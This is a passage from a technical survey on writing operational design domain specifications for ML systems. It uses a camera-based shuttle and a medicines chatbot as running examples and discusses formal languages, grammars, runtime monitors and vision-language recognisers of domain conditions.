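for every person p: if (p, within 10 m, ego) and (p, in, shuttle's lane), then the detector marks p.

This check depends on an accurate graph. If a program builds the graph from the glare picture, it will have no point for the man in the dark coat. The rule about every person is then true because the graph contains no people, so the check passes because the camera has failed. Testers can avoid this by building the graph from a simulator's records or from careful human labels, but the shuttle has neither on the road.

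### Requirements as sentences

Mozumder and colleagues write requirements in a fixed template, which states what the learned component shall do if a precondition holds. In one of their examples, a model that steers and accelerates shall not accelerate if "a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane." Each phrase in the precondition comes from a glossary and is either true or false of a given image.

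Their method, RBT4DNN, turns the sentence into tests. It labels the training pictures with glossary phrases, using scene graphs for the driving data, and selects the pictures that satisfy the precondition. It fine-tunes an image generator on those, generates new pictures and checks the model's output on each one. The generator learns what "in the same lane" looks like from examples, so nobody has to define it in pixels.

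The generated pictures don't always match the sentence. Separately trained classifiers, which also make mistakes, labelled 82.3% of the driving pictures on average as meeting their preconditions, and only 65% for one requirement.

Mozumder and colleagues report that their tests found failures for 17 of 19 requirements, with false positive rates below 11.5%. Those rates are shares of all tests rather than of failures, so they can be low even when every failure is a false positive. One requirement had the model accelerate at a green light when no vehicle was within 10 metres. Its false positive rate was 11.3%, but all 30 failures that the researchers inspected involved a vehicle within 10 metres, so none showed that the model had violated the requirement. The generator hadn't learned the distance, and when the researchers retrained it without pictures of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, only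 one test in 1,000 failed.

In another failure, the model often didn't slow down for a red light, but the light was far down the road in the failing pictures that the researchers inspected. They suggest adding a distance to the wording, such as "within 25 meters".

The rule about not accelerating has a similar problem at low speeds. Mozumder and colleagues chose 10 metres because it is shorter than the gap a driver should keep under the two-second rule, so that any breach of the requirement would also breach Virginia's law on following too closely. But 10 metres is shorter than the two-second gap only above 18 km/h. At 15 km/h the gap is 8.3 metres, so a shuttle 9 metres behind a car may be following lawfully. The precondition would need to include the vehicle's own speed, which a single picture doesn't show.

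### Concepts scored by a vision-language model

A vision-language model such as CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and its training pulls matching pairs together. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use this to give words a meaning in a formal language. The strength of a concept in picture x is

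strength(concept, x) = cos(embedding of x, average embedding of captions about the concept).

The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Rules then compare strengths. For example, `predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears` requires wheels to be more strongly present than ears whenever a classifier predicts "truck".

For the shuttle, an engineer could write `washed_out > clear_view` and exclude every picture where this is true. This is the most direct way to describe the January glare in any of these languages, and it needs no labelled examples. But the comparison has no units, so it can't express 10 metres or a fifth of the pixels. It also scores the picture as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the glare covers the pedestrian.

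Absolute statements, such as "this picture has glare", depend on which concepts are in the vocabulary. In this language, a picture "has" a concept if that concept scores higher than every other concept on a list, which Mangal and colleagues usually limit to concepts irrelevant to the picture. If somebody adds "fog" to the shuttle's list, a picture that used to have glare may no longer have it, even though the picture and the rule are the same.

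Mangal and colleagues checked 522 comparisons, such as whether wheels score higher than wings in pictures of trucks, on a dataset of ten classes. Most held for a consistently high share of the pictures, apart from the comparisons involving the concept "text". The vocabulary covered attributes of objects, such as wheels, ears and tails, so the results don't show how well CLIP would score glare or a dirty lens.

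Mangal and colleagues also tried to *prove* rules for a whole region of inputs, which requires defining the region. Most possible arrays of pixels are meaningless noise, and they call it an unsolved problem to define mathematically which ones belong to realistic data. Instead, they use a box that allows each of the 512 numbers in the embedding to take any value between the smallest and largest found in a set of pictures. This is a loose data boundary in the model's own coordinates. If one number rises with brightness and another with sharpness, and every bright picture in the set is sharp, the box still includes bright, blurred pictures that nobody collected.

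### How much degradation to tolerate

A limit on image quality needs a number, and "a fifth of the pixels" was arbitrary. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes taking the number from people. Engineers choose a vision task and a kind of image change that matters for safety. They show people changed pictures and measure how much visible change they can tolerate before their performance suffers. The machine then has to cope with the same range. In outline, for an original picture x and a changed copy x′:

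if visible change(x, x′) ≤ human limit, then the system must still perform reliably on x′.

The limit applies to the visible change rather than to the setting that produced it, because the same increase in brightness can ruin a pale picture and barely affect a dark one.

The method suits laboratory tests better than a moving shuttle, which has no clean copy of the scene for comparison. It also sets no requirement beyond the human limit. If people can't find the man in the glare, the method allows the detector to miss him too, so the specification needs another rule for that case, such as stopping. The human limit is also measured with people judging pictures, who can't lower a visor and slow down as a driver facing the same glare would.

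### Conditions that last

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define conditions by example. An engineer collects reference pictures of glare, and a new frame counts as glare if its embedding lies within a threshold distance ε of the nearest one. Temporal operators then combine such conditions: G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". For the shuttle,

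clear_view U at_stop

means that the view must stay clear in every frame until the shuttle reaches its stop.

In one of their examples, a robot should not be holding an object. The distances to the reference pictures in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold ε is 0.409. The condition holds in the first three frames and fails in the fourth, when the robot grasps the object, so "always" is false.

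One way to set the threshold ε is to record several runs, note the largest distance in each run at which the condition actually held, and sort these distances. With 19 runs and an accepted error of 10%, ε is the 18th smallest distance. There is then at least a 90% chance that, in a new run, the monitor recognises the condition in every frame where it holds. This guarantee requires the new run to take place under the same circumstances as the recorded ones, so it may not hold in June if ε was set from runs on January mornings.

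In a simulated navigation task, this method had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.79 for reaching a goal, compared with 0.83 and 0.87 for a threshold chosen to balance both kinds of error. On real recordings of robot arms, Kapoor and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.813, which combines precision and recall. A vision-language model that judged the same frames scored 0.390, but it was a small model from 2024, and there were only five tasks. None of the experiments involved road traffic.

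The syntax can't express time limits, so an engineer can't write "glare for no more than one second" as a formula, although a program could evaluate "always glare" over a moving window of one second. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that people can't fully interpret the conditions. If twenty reference pictures of glare all show the same street, the monitor may react to the street rather than the glare. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, an earlier language they cite, uses named objects and combines them with time and position, but a person or program must first detect the objects.

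### One shuttle requirement, written twice

Take this requirement: by day, with low sun ahead, the detector shall mark a person standing 4 to 10 metres in front of the shuttle. In Scenic, the conditions might be:

```
param time = 8.5
param weather = 'CLEAR'
ego = Shuttle on route, facing sun_heading
person = Pedestrian ahead of ego by Range(4, 10)
```

An engineer would have to define `Shuttle`, `route` and `sun_heading` elsewhere. In the template that Mozumder and colleagues use, the requirement becomes:

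*If a person is between 4 and 10 metres away and in front, and low sun shines into the camera, then the detector shall mark the person.*

Both versions can produce test pictures, but they leave different things open.

| | Scenic program | If-then-shall sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the person | Exact, by Scenic's geometry | As accurate as the generator's grasp of distance |
| Strength of the glare | Up to the simulator | Up to the pictures that somebody labelled "low sun" |
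| Other people | Only those the program adds | Any number, so "the person" may be ambiguous |
| What the detector must do | Missing; the tester adds it | Stated, but without how closely the box must fit |

Neither version specifies how much glare is too much. If a generated picture is completely white, the detector fails the test, even though no detector could have passed. Adding "and a person can see the pedestrian in the picture" to the conditions would fix this, provided someone measures what people can see.

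### From the specification to the dataset

A specification must also connect to the images that developers use to train and test the system. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe treats an ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines a model of the vehicle's own motion, models of other moving objects and a description of the environment. A motion model gives the region an object may occupy, its range of speeds and its possible paths. Logical constraints then remove implausible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway.

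The link to the data is what Rabe calls a support function. For each scenario s, it returns σ(s), the set of recordings in the dataset that show that scenario. Rabe describes three properties in words, which one could write as follows:

- completeness: σ(s) contains at least one recording for every scenario s
- sufficient support: σ(s) contains at least n recordings, for a chosen minimum n
- support distribution: the sizes of the sets σ(s) represent the ODD without bias.

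Rabe leaves open whether "without bias" means equal numbers for every scenario or numbers in proportion to actual use.

If σ(s) is empty, developers still need to record data for s. A picture that belongs to no σ(s) shows something outside the ODD. In Rabe's process, developers describe the ODD in ordinary language, break it into dimensions, formalise it, compare the dataset with it, and then add missing recordings and remove unnecessary ones.

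That last step could remove useful pictures with glare. One of Rabe's example conditions is illumination of at least 500 lux, which a sunny morning easily meets, so both January pictures would support the same scenario. A developer who thinks the dataset has enough dry mornings might delete the glare picture as redundant. Rabe expects that removing data this way will preserve performance, but leaves tests on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes, three standard driving datasets, to future work.

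### Constructs for a perception language

A language for camera specifications would need at least the following constructs. The numbers in the examples are only illustrations.

| Construct | Example for the shuttle | Case that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between the world and a named sensor | Front camera more than 20° away from the sun | The north-facing and east-facing pictures had the same weather |
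| A limit on image quality, with its measure | At most 20% of pixels at maximum brightness | The glare picture meets a 500-lux minimum |
| "Every" and "no", applied to objects | Every person within 10 m is at least 100 pixels tall | A query for one pedestrian also returns crowds |
| A value for "cannot tell" | If the lane isn't visible, "no person" is unknown | A graph without the man in the glare passes the rule |
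| Distances with units and a margin of error | 10 m ± 0.5 m | Generated pictures had vehicles closer than the sentence allowed |
| The vehicle's own state | Speed above 18 km/h | A gap of 9 m can be lawful at 15 km/h |
| Duration | Glare for at most 1 s | A flash between buildings and a minute of sun can contain identical frames |
| A named source for every value, with its version | Occlusion from human labels, version 3 | Wrong labels put pedestrians in the intersection, and a new concept can change old verdicts |
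| Separate conditions and required behaviour | If a person could see the pedestrian, the detector shall mark them | A completely white test picture counts as a failure of the detector |

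## What a specification for text and speech inputs must express

A camera specification can use physical quantities such as rainfall in millimetres per hour, which an engineer can measure with a gauge that is independent of the detector. There is very little to measure in a message to the medicines assistant. A limit on its length is easy to write and check, but length has almost no bearing on whether the assistant should answer.

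A range such as "up to 7.6 mm/h" works because a small change in the number means a small change in the conditions it measures. Text has no such scale. "I can take aspirin" and "I can't take aspirin" differ by two characters but have opposite meanings. "Aspirin is off limits for me" means much the same as the second sentence but shares only one word with it.

A message can also contain any number of items. The shuttle's five attributes give 108 combinations for each pedestrian, but a message may name one product or six, mention three relatives and ask two things about each. No table with a fixed number of columns can describe every such message. Rules about "every person" dealt with the same difficulty in pictures with several pedestrians. Sentences can also report other sentences, as in "my sister says her doctor told her to stop taking it", so somebody has to work out whose medicine the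 question is about before applying any rule.

The rest of the meaning comes from the speaker and the situation. Suppose a woman types, "How much can she have? She's 14 kilos." She doesn't name a product or give an age, but a pharmacist would infer that the patient is a small child. If she had written "14 stone", the patient would almost certainly be an adult.

Speech adds some quantities that engineers can measure, such as background noise and words per minute, which help predict whether a recogniser will transcribe the words correctly. The transcript still presents all the difficulties of text input.

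### Candidate attributes

A text specification needs attributes that describe the request and its circumstances. These are some candidates:

| Attribute | Possible values for the assistant | Why it is hard to read from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Dose, side effects, combining products, diagnosis | "My head hurts, what should I take?" asks for a product and, in effect, a diagnosis |
| Subject | Products, by ingredient, strength and country | People write "the pink ones" |
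| Language and register | English, Spanish, mixed; clinical or colloquial | "This cough is killing me" is rarely an emergency |
| Form and noise | Length, typing errors, dictated speech | An error can make one medicine's name look like another's |
| User's role | Patient, parent, carer, pharmacist | Users seldom mention it, and the assistant can't check |
| Conversation state | Products and people mentioned so far | "And with food?" has no subject of its own |
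| Documents and tool results | A pasted leaflet or a search result, with source and date | The text may concern another product, or contain instructions aimed at the software |

A specification can use a regulator's list of medicines to define its subject, but it has to name the country because the lists differ. Melatonin, for example, is sold without a prescription in the United States but requires one in Britain. Even when the specification names a country, a message rarely reveals where its author is.

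Correcting a typing error can make an input that is outside the domain appear to be inside it. Zyrtec is a hay fever tablet that Americans can buy without a prescription, and Zyprexa is a prescription drug for psychosis. If a spelling corrector has only the permitted products in its word list, it may change "Zyrexa" to Zyrtec, although the user probably meant Zyprexa. The corrector therefore needs a list of all medicines, including those outside the domain.

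The specification must include an attribute for the source of each piece of text, because the model usually receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and search results, such as a leaflet, as one long string. A rule such as "the user must ask about a non-prescription product" can be applied only if the software records which text came from the user.

### Four questions for the assistant

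Suppose the assistant's two languages are English and Spanish. Its original rule requires an adult, one of these languages and a product sold without a prescription.

A man asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back, and is it all right with my warfarin?" Ibuprofen is inside the domain at low strengths, but warfarin, which slows blood clotting, is a prescription drug. The assistant may advise on warfarin if the rule requires *some* product to be non-prescription, but the whole question is outside the domain if the rule requires *every* product to be. Splitting the message and answering only the permitted half is the most dangerous choice, because the man would be told that ibuprofen is fine for back pain but not that combining it with warfarin raises his risk of bleeding.

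In the second case, the original rule allows the mother's question about fever syrup for her four-year-old. Adding an attribute for the age of the person who will take the medicine fixes this, but many messages don't state the age. The message about 14 kilos gives enough information for a good guess, but "How much can she have?" on its own does not, so the specification needs a value for "unknown".

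The third question is "¿Puedo tomar ibuprofeno if I already had paracetamol this morning?" Bilingual people often write like this. If the language attribute must have exactly one value, the message is neither English nor Spanish, and a strict rule excludes it even though the same question in either language would pass. The attribute should hold a set of languages, and the rule should require every language in the set to be permitted. Someone then has to decide whether "paracetamol", which is the same word in both languages, counts towards either.

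In the last case, the user first asks whether loratadine or cetirizine, two hay fever medicines, causes less drowsiness. The next message is "Can I take two?" It names no product, so a rule applied only to the latest message has no product name to check. Even with the earlier turn included, the question is still ambiguous, because "two" could mean two tablets of either medicine or one of each.

### Grammars with constraints

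Programmers have a milder version of this problem whenever software reads structured text, such as a spreadsheet file. They describe the valid files with a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules for building larger pieces of text from smaller ones. A tiny grammar for the assistant might be:

```
<start>   ::= "Can " <taker> " take " <product> "?"
            | "Can " <taker> " take " <product> " with " <product> "?"
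<taker>   ::= "I" | "my husband" | "my four-year-old"
<product> ::= "ibuprofen" | "loratadine" | "warfarin"
```

It generates 3 × 3 = 9 questions about one product and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 about two, which makes 36. A grammar of this kind controls the form of a text but can't easily relate distant parts of it to each other. Steinhöfel and Zeller created ISLa, a language that adds such conditions on top of a grammar. One example in Steinhöfel (2022), in *Electronic Appendix to "Input Invariants"*, concerns a text format in which a row of symbols underlines each title. The row must be at least as long as the title:

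```
str.len(<section-title>.<underline>) >=
 str.len(<section-title>.<title-text>)
```

In the same style, the assistant's rule could be:

```
(forall <product> p: (p = "ibuprofen" or p = "loratadine")) and
(forall <taker> t: (t = "I" or t = "my husband"))
```

This keeps 2 × 2 = 4 questions about one product and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 about two, so 12 of the 36 questions are inside the domain. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" is outside because the first line applies to every product in the question.

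A program can always decide whether a message satisfies this rule. It parses the message into a tree whose branches are the takers and products, and tests the conditions on each branch. The tree is finite, so the test ends. The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Constraints* lists an ISLa command, `check`, for this purpose.

The grammar sets an exact boundary, but some questions fall on the wrong side of it. "Is ibuprofen OK for me?" is excluded, although it means the same as a question that the grammar accepts. The grammar also accepts "Can I take ibuprofen with ibuprofen?", which names the same drug twice. Adding more phrasings reduces the number of valid questions that are excluded, but no one has a complete list of the ways people ask about ibuprofen.

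Grammars are more useful for conversation state than one might expect. ISLa's documentation includes a constraint for a small programming language, under which a program must give a variable a value before using it. The word "it" in a conversation resembles such a variable. If the grammar covers a whole conversation, one can write:

```
forall <pronoun> it:
  exists <product> p: before(p, it)
```

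This requires a product to be mentioned before every pronoun. It rules out a conversation that opens with "Can I take it?", but it can't be used to determine which product "it" refers to.

Fandango, a more recent tool, also combines grammars with constraints. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (2025) contrasts the two tools' methods of producing valid inputs: ISLa calls the Z3 solver, while Fandango uses evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the better ones. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) extends Fandango to exchanges between several parties, with constraints that can refer to earlier messages. In outline, and not in Fandango's own syntax, a rule for follow-ups might be:

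conversation = question, answer, follow-up

product(follow-up) = product(question)

Fandango can generate messages that satisfy such constraints and check replies against them. This extension is for protocols, in which programs exchange messages of a fixed form. For "Can I take two?", somebody would first have to supply product(follow-up), the value that is in doubt.

These tools are good sources of test inputs. *FLAT* (2025), short for "formal languages as types", treats a grammar with constraints as a type, much as Pkl restricts a lane width to certain numbers. According to the paper, the type describes the valid input space, and a generator can draw random tests from it. Testers can also measure how much of the grammar their inputs have used. But Steinhöfel acknowledges that ISLa's prototype usually misses some solutions, so a generator's failure to produce a message doesn't prove that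 the message is outside the valid input space.

Writing the constraints takes effort even for a formal language. *Fuzzing MLIR Compilers with Custom Mutation Synthesis* (2024) describes trying to use ISLa for MLIR, a format in which compilers represent programs. The researchers wrote a grammar for only 25 operations. With the constraints on, ISLa produced only one of them, an operation that has no effect, and the researchers had to turn the constraints off to get the other 24. A graduate student spent several more days debugging. ISLa may have improved since, but a grammar of questions about medicines would have to be far larger than a grammar for 25 operations.

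Software can learn a grammar from examples instead, and *FLAT* describes several methods for this. But a grammar learned from last year's questions would describe the data boundary, and the designers would still have to decide which of those questions the assistant should answer.

### Restricted phraseology

Air traffic control takes the opposite approach and restricts what people say. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires standard phrases, so that an instruction might be "Northair two seven, descend flight level nine zero". A grammar can describe this pattern easily:

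```
<instruction> ::= <callsign> ", descend flight level " <digits>
```

*Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) notes that real communications may deviate from the standard. A recogniser would reject some genuine instructions if it accepted only standard phrases, but would gain little from the grammar if it accepted everything.

*Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and known as MLEAP, includes an operational design domain for this kind of speech. The study used an Airbus system that transcribes controllers' instructions, and it describes the domain by noise types, airports with their checkpoint names, accents and speech rates. The target is a word error rate of 10%, whatever the noise, accent or speed. On average, that allows one wrong word in a ten-word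 instruction, and the wrong word may be a digit of the altitude.

Some of the four attributes are better specified than others. The requirements name French and Chinese accents. For audio quality, they use PESQ, an algorithm that predicts how listeners would rate a recording. Its scores run from 1 to 4.5, and the study gives 3.8 as acceptable for a telephone voice but doesn't specify how far below that a cockpit radio may fall. For speech rate, there is only the observation that controllers talk faster than people do in daily life. The Airbus project that supplied the system didn't evaluate speech rate, so no range is given for it.

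The description has no attribute for emergencies. All the recordings come from normal situations, but the four attributes would not exclude a mayday call in a French accent over a clear channel. The declared boundary is therefore wider than the data boundary, and a wrong transcript could matter most in the emergencies missing from the data.

Several of the study's challenges, which it takes from an earlier survey, concern meaning rather than sound:

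- Digits may belong to a flight number or to something else, and the words around them can look alike.
- A controller's instruction should start with the aircraft's identification, and a pilot's repetition should end with it. Some pilots start with it too, so word order doesn't reliably reveal who is speaking.
- Radar and flight plans contain information that helps to correct a transcript, so the words alone may not be enough.
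- Controllers use words outside the ICAO vocabulary, and phraseology differs from one airport to another.

The study also uses "code switching" in two senses. In one passage it means using two languages in one utterance, as in the question about ibuprofeno. In another it refers to ICAO's standard pronunciations, which help listeners distinguish similar-sounding words. A clause that said "no code switching" could therefore exclude bilingual speech or non-standard pronunciation, depending on which passage its author had read.

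The medicines assistant can't require its users to learn phraseology, but it can get some of the same benefit from a form. If the assistant asks for the product and the patient's age in separate fields before the conversation starts, the rule can test those fields exactly. The user may still enter the wrong age or later ask about someone else.

### Matrices and assertions

Many developers of language systems specify them through tests. One layout is a matrix of capabilities and test types, as in CheckList. For the assistant's attribute recogniser, part of such a matrix might be:

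| Capability | Fixed result | Change that should make no difference | Change that should make a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the product | "Can I take ibuprofen?" gives ibuprofen | "ibuprofen" becomes "ibuprofeno" | "ibuprofen" becomes "warfarin" |
| Identify the patient | "Can my son, 4, take it?" gives a child | "son" becomes "daughter" | "4" becomes "34" |
| Follow the conversation | "And with food?" after a question on loratadine gives loratadine | An unrelated "thank you" comes between them | A question on cetirizine comes between them |

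The last two columns work without a scale for meaning. A tester only needs to know that the verdict should change between "ibuprofen" and "warfarin", not how far apart their meanings are. But the matrix covers only chosen examples. A new message that appears in no cell has no verdict, so the matrix can't be used to classify it as inside or outside the domain.

Assertions check a system's output on every run. In a typical pipeline, a developer writes a prompt template with a gap for the user's data, and the model responds to the filled-in template. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,087 templates that developers had shared publicly, along with 12,623 criteria for such assertions. For example, one template asks for the highlights of a financial table, and a matching criterion is that the response lists no more than five.

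The developers wrote the templates, but GPT-4o generated the criteria. When the researchers checked its first lists for 20 templates, they added an average of 1.35 criteria per list and removed 1.1. GPT-4o then revised its lists in two further steps, and in a sample of 200 templates the reviewers added an average of fewer than 0.02 criteria per list and removed fewer than 0.2. This shows that the reviewers found the final lists sensible, but not that the developers would have chosen the same criteria.

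Vir and colleagues count a criterion as good if it follows from the prompt and can be measured. They reject "specific and not overly broad", for example, as vague. By that standard, "at most 1,000 characters" would be a good condition for the medicines assistant because code can check it. "Not a request for diagnosis" would be doubtful because checking it takes a human or another language model, and model judges don't always agree with people.

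An assertion on the output also doesn't work as a membership rule for inputs. For example, "The reply recommends only products on the approved list" can fail when the question was permitted, and it can pass when the question should never have reached the model but the answer happened to be harmless. Developers could use the same kind of check as a membership rule by applying it to inputs before they reach the model.

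### Ordinary language, and what a program can decide

The simplest specification is a sentence, such as "This assistant answers adults' questions, in English or Spanish, about medicines sold without prescription." A buyer, a pharmacist and a user can all read it, unlike the ISLa constraint. It also covers phrasings that nobody anticipated. But two careful readers may disagree about whether it covers the question from the mother with the four-year-old, because "adults' questions" could mean questions asked by adults or questions about adult patients.

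A language model can use the sentence to classify each message. This produces a verdict every time, so in a narrow sense it decides membership. But the verdict depends on the model as much as on the sentence, and a different model, or the next version of the same one, may interpret "adults' questions" differently. Detecting off-topic messages this way is useful, but it replaces the written rule with a recogniser that needs its own testing.

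| Formalism | Sample | Can a program decide membership from the text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar with constraints | Every product is ibuprofen or loratadine | Yes, but harmless paraphrases fall outside |
| Restricted phraseology | Callsign, "descend flight level", digits | Yes for a correct transcript; no for the sound itself |
| Matrix of capabilities and test types | "Son" becomes "daughter", same verdict | No, it covers only the listed examples |
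| Developers' assertions | At most five highlights | Only if the assertion applies to inputs and code can check it |
| Scope statement | "Adults' questions … about medicines" | No, a reader has to interpret it |

A designer who wants exact decisions about which inputs are in the domain, and also wants users to ask questions in their own words, has to combine two kinds of check. Code can check the fields of a form, the length of a message and any product names it finds, and a human or a tested recogniser can judge the rest.

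### Whether a general-purpose model can have a domain

The medicines assistant has a purpose, so the subject of its specification is clear. However, most such assistants run on a model that can also write poems and debug programs. In 2023 Heidy Khlaaf, then writing for the security company Trail of Bits, proposed defining operational design domains for these general-purpose systems too.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to assess its risks as a whole without a defined domain, and calls the task "intractable". Khlaaf concludes that a model deployed in many fields needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She sees no reason to first solve the problem of evaluating a model on every conceivable task.

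Her taxonomy has five top-level categories: the field of application, the people involved, the vector or attack surface, protected characteristics such as age and language, and assets such as data and money. Each has subcategories that organisations may extend. "Human Health" is one of 17 fields of application, so an assistant for hay fever tablets and a program that plans surgery would both have the same field.

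Much of this describes a deployment rather than a message. "Training data" and "model owner" are sensible headings for a hazard search, but they don't help a team decide whether the question about warfarin is inside the domain. Khlaaf's domain would therefore frame a risk assessment, but a team would still have to write the membership rule. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* uses the ODD similarly for systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, and pairs it with the concept of behaviour competency.

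The objection is that a general-purpose model has no bounded use. SAE defines an ODD by what a system is designed for, and developers design these models for many uses. After release, people keep finding uses that no developer listed. An ODD that included all of these uses would exclude almost nothing, and a narrower one would misdescribe a product that accepts any text.

Defenders of ODDs can reply that the deployed application has bounds even if the model doesn't. The medicines assistant consists of a model, instructions, a form, a list of products and a group of intended users, all of which its owner can specify and test. Users' freedom to type anything poses no special difficulty, because snow can also fall on a shuttle whose domain excludes it. In both cases the owner has to recognise the excluded condition and plan what the system should do.

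This reply seems right for the assistant, but it doesn't answer the objection for the model on its own. A supplier that sells access to a model can't assess uses it doesn't know about. It can publish the conditions it tested the model under, which would help each customer write a domain, but those conditions are a data boundary and don't limit use. Some harms may also come from uses that no customer has listed, for instance when somebody uses the model directly for a purpose that no application would permit.

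The reply is weakest when the product is a general chatbot. For *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir and colleagues left out a template that only told the model it was a helpful assistant and then inserted the user's message, because it described no task from which to derive criteria. Yet "general-purpose chatbots" is the largest category among the templates they kept, with 181 of the 2,087, and these templates contain enough instructions to yield criteria for the chatbot's responses. So a developer can constrain how a general chatbot behaves without constraining what people ask it, which may be the more realistic way to specify such a product.

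### A partial specification of the assistant

A specification for the medicines assistant can go further. The version below assumes that the user first fills in a short form with the patient's age and the user's own role. The 1,000-character limit is only an example.

| Clause | What a program can check | Human judgement still needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task: the message asks about dose, side effects or combining products, not for a diagnosis | Little, beyond a few fixed phrases | Yes: where advice about a symptom becomes a diagnosis |
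| 2. Subject: every medicine in the question is on one country's list of non-prescription products, at the stated strength | The list, once it has a name and a strength | Yes: for descriptions such as "the pink ones" |
| 3. Patient: the person who will take the medicine is at least 18 | The age in the form | Yes, if the message seems to concern someone else |
| 4. User's role: the patient or an adult carer | The option chosen in the form | No, though nobody verifies the choice |
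| 5. Language: English, Spanish or a mixture | Most long messages, with a tested recogniser | Yes: for slang and for messages of two or three words |
| 6. Form: typed text of at most 1,000 characters | Everything | No |
| 7. Conversation: each reference to an earlier medicine has exactly one possible meaning, and that medicine meets clause 2 | Whether earlier turns name one medicine or several | Yes, if they name several |
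| 8. Documents: leaflets come from an approved collection, in the current version | Source and version | Yes: whether the leaflet covers this question |

Each clause can be true, false or unknown, and a message is inside the domain only if every clause is true. A single false clause puts it outside. If no clause is false but at least one is unknown, the assistant should ask the user before it answers. This saves some human judgement, because once a program finds a false clause, the unknown ones don't have to be settled.

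The question about ibuprofen and warfarin fails clause 2, so it is outside the domain, but that doesn't determine how the program should reply. A bare refusal might leave the man to take both drugs, so the required behaviour should include telling him to speak to a pharmacist or doctor first. The mother's question fails clause 3 if she enters her child's age in the form. If she enters her own age, the program has to detect from her message that the child is four.

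The question in two languages can pass all the clauses if the recogniser can handle the mix of languages and the form gives an adult's age. "Can I take two?" leaves clause 7 unknown, because the earlier turn named both loratadine and cetirizine. The assistant has to ask which one the user means, and if the answer is "one of each", the question is now about combining two medicines.

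## Deciding automatically whether an input lies inside the domain

Applying the medicines assistant's specification requires checking whether each clause holds for a given message, and applying the shuttle's requires telling heavy rain from light. An engineer can automate the decision about each input in two ways. The first is to build attribute recognisers and apply the membership rule to their output. If the recognisers return "night" and "heavy rain", the rule puts the picture outside the domain, and anyone can see why. The second is to train a detector on examples, without naming any attributes. The detector scores how unusual each input is and rejects those that score too high.

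### Reading the attributes

Ordinary instruments are often the best way to tell whether an input lies inside the domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes an experiment in which an aircraft finds the runway by camera. The domain is mostly a cone-shaped approach region with limits on distance, angle and tilt. Satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply these values, so the check doesn't need the image. Only 64% of the images in a public training set of 12,212 passed this check. The domain also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the check had to skip that condition because the dataset has no weather records.

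No convenient instrument can detect some conditions, such as a worn lane marking. A vision-language model might recognise them without special training (zero-shot recognition), so engineers could add a condition by writing another line in the prompt. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues tested this with four models in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026).

The study's dataset has ten pictures for each of 232 conditions, some of them taken from the ISO 34503 taxonomy: 27 kinds of traffic sign, 55 road markings, 96 elements of scenery, 12 weather conditions and 42 "trigger conditions", such as signs that are hard to read. It leaves out pedestrians and vehicles, and most of the pictures show daytime scenes. Each picture is labelled only with its main condition, so the study could measure only recall, the share of pictures for which the model's tags included that condition. Recall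 doesn't penalise wrong tags, so a model that tagged every picture with all 232 conditions would get a perfect score.

The prompt made a large difference. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

| Prompt | Recall | Length in tokens, without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Name the type of road, then the conditions that fit it | 0.22 | 372 |
| Answer, then check the answer again | 0.36 | 2,793 |
| One list of all 232 conditions | 0.40 | 1,371 |
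| Five "experts", one for each group of conditions | 0.59 | 2,117 |
| Five experts with definitions and reasoning steps | 0.73 | 24,460 |

The best prompt is about 18 times as long as the simple list, and the model has to process the picture five times. Asking for the road type first gave the worst results, probably because a wrong road type rules out the right condition.

Ünal and colleagues then gave the best prompt to all four models:

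| Recall for | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Trigger conditions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The weather row is based on only 120 pictures, so Maverick's lead over GPT-4o in that row is about six pictures. Maverick was less reliable on rare markings and small defects in the road, and Molmo had trouble with lane counts, damaged surfaces and bad weather.

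Errors add up when a rule combines conditions. Suppose a recogniser detects heavy rain and darkness each 72% of the time. The shuttle's rule excludes only the two together, so the recogniser has to detect both. If the errors are independent, it does so 0.72 × 0.72 = 52% of the time, and the check would miss almost half of the rainy nights.

Ünal and colleagues measured false tags on Mapillary Vistas, a street dataset with labels for many objects in each picture. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.82, so 18% of its detections were wrong. Gemini had higher recall (0.98) but lower precision (0.71), and over half of Molmo's detections were false. The researchers conclude that a recall of 0.73 isn't enough for a recogniser that works alone in a moving vehicle, but that the models could help with offline work, such as auditing a route, if people check the results. They leave newer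 models such as GPT-5 to future work.

### Tags for rare conditions

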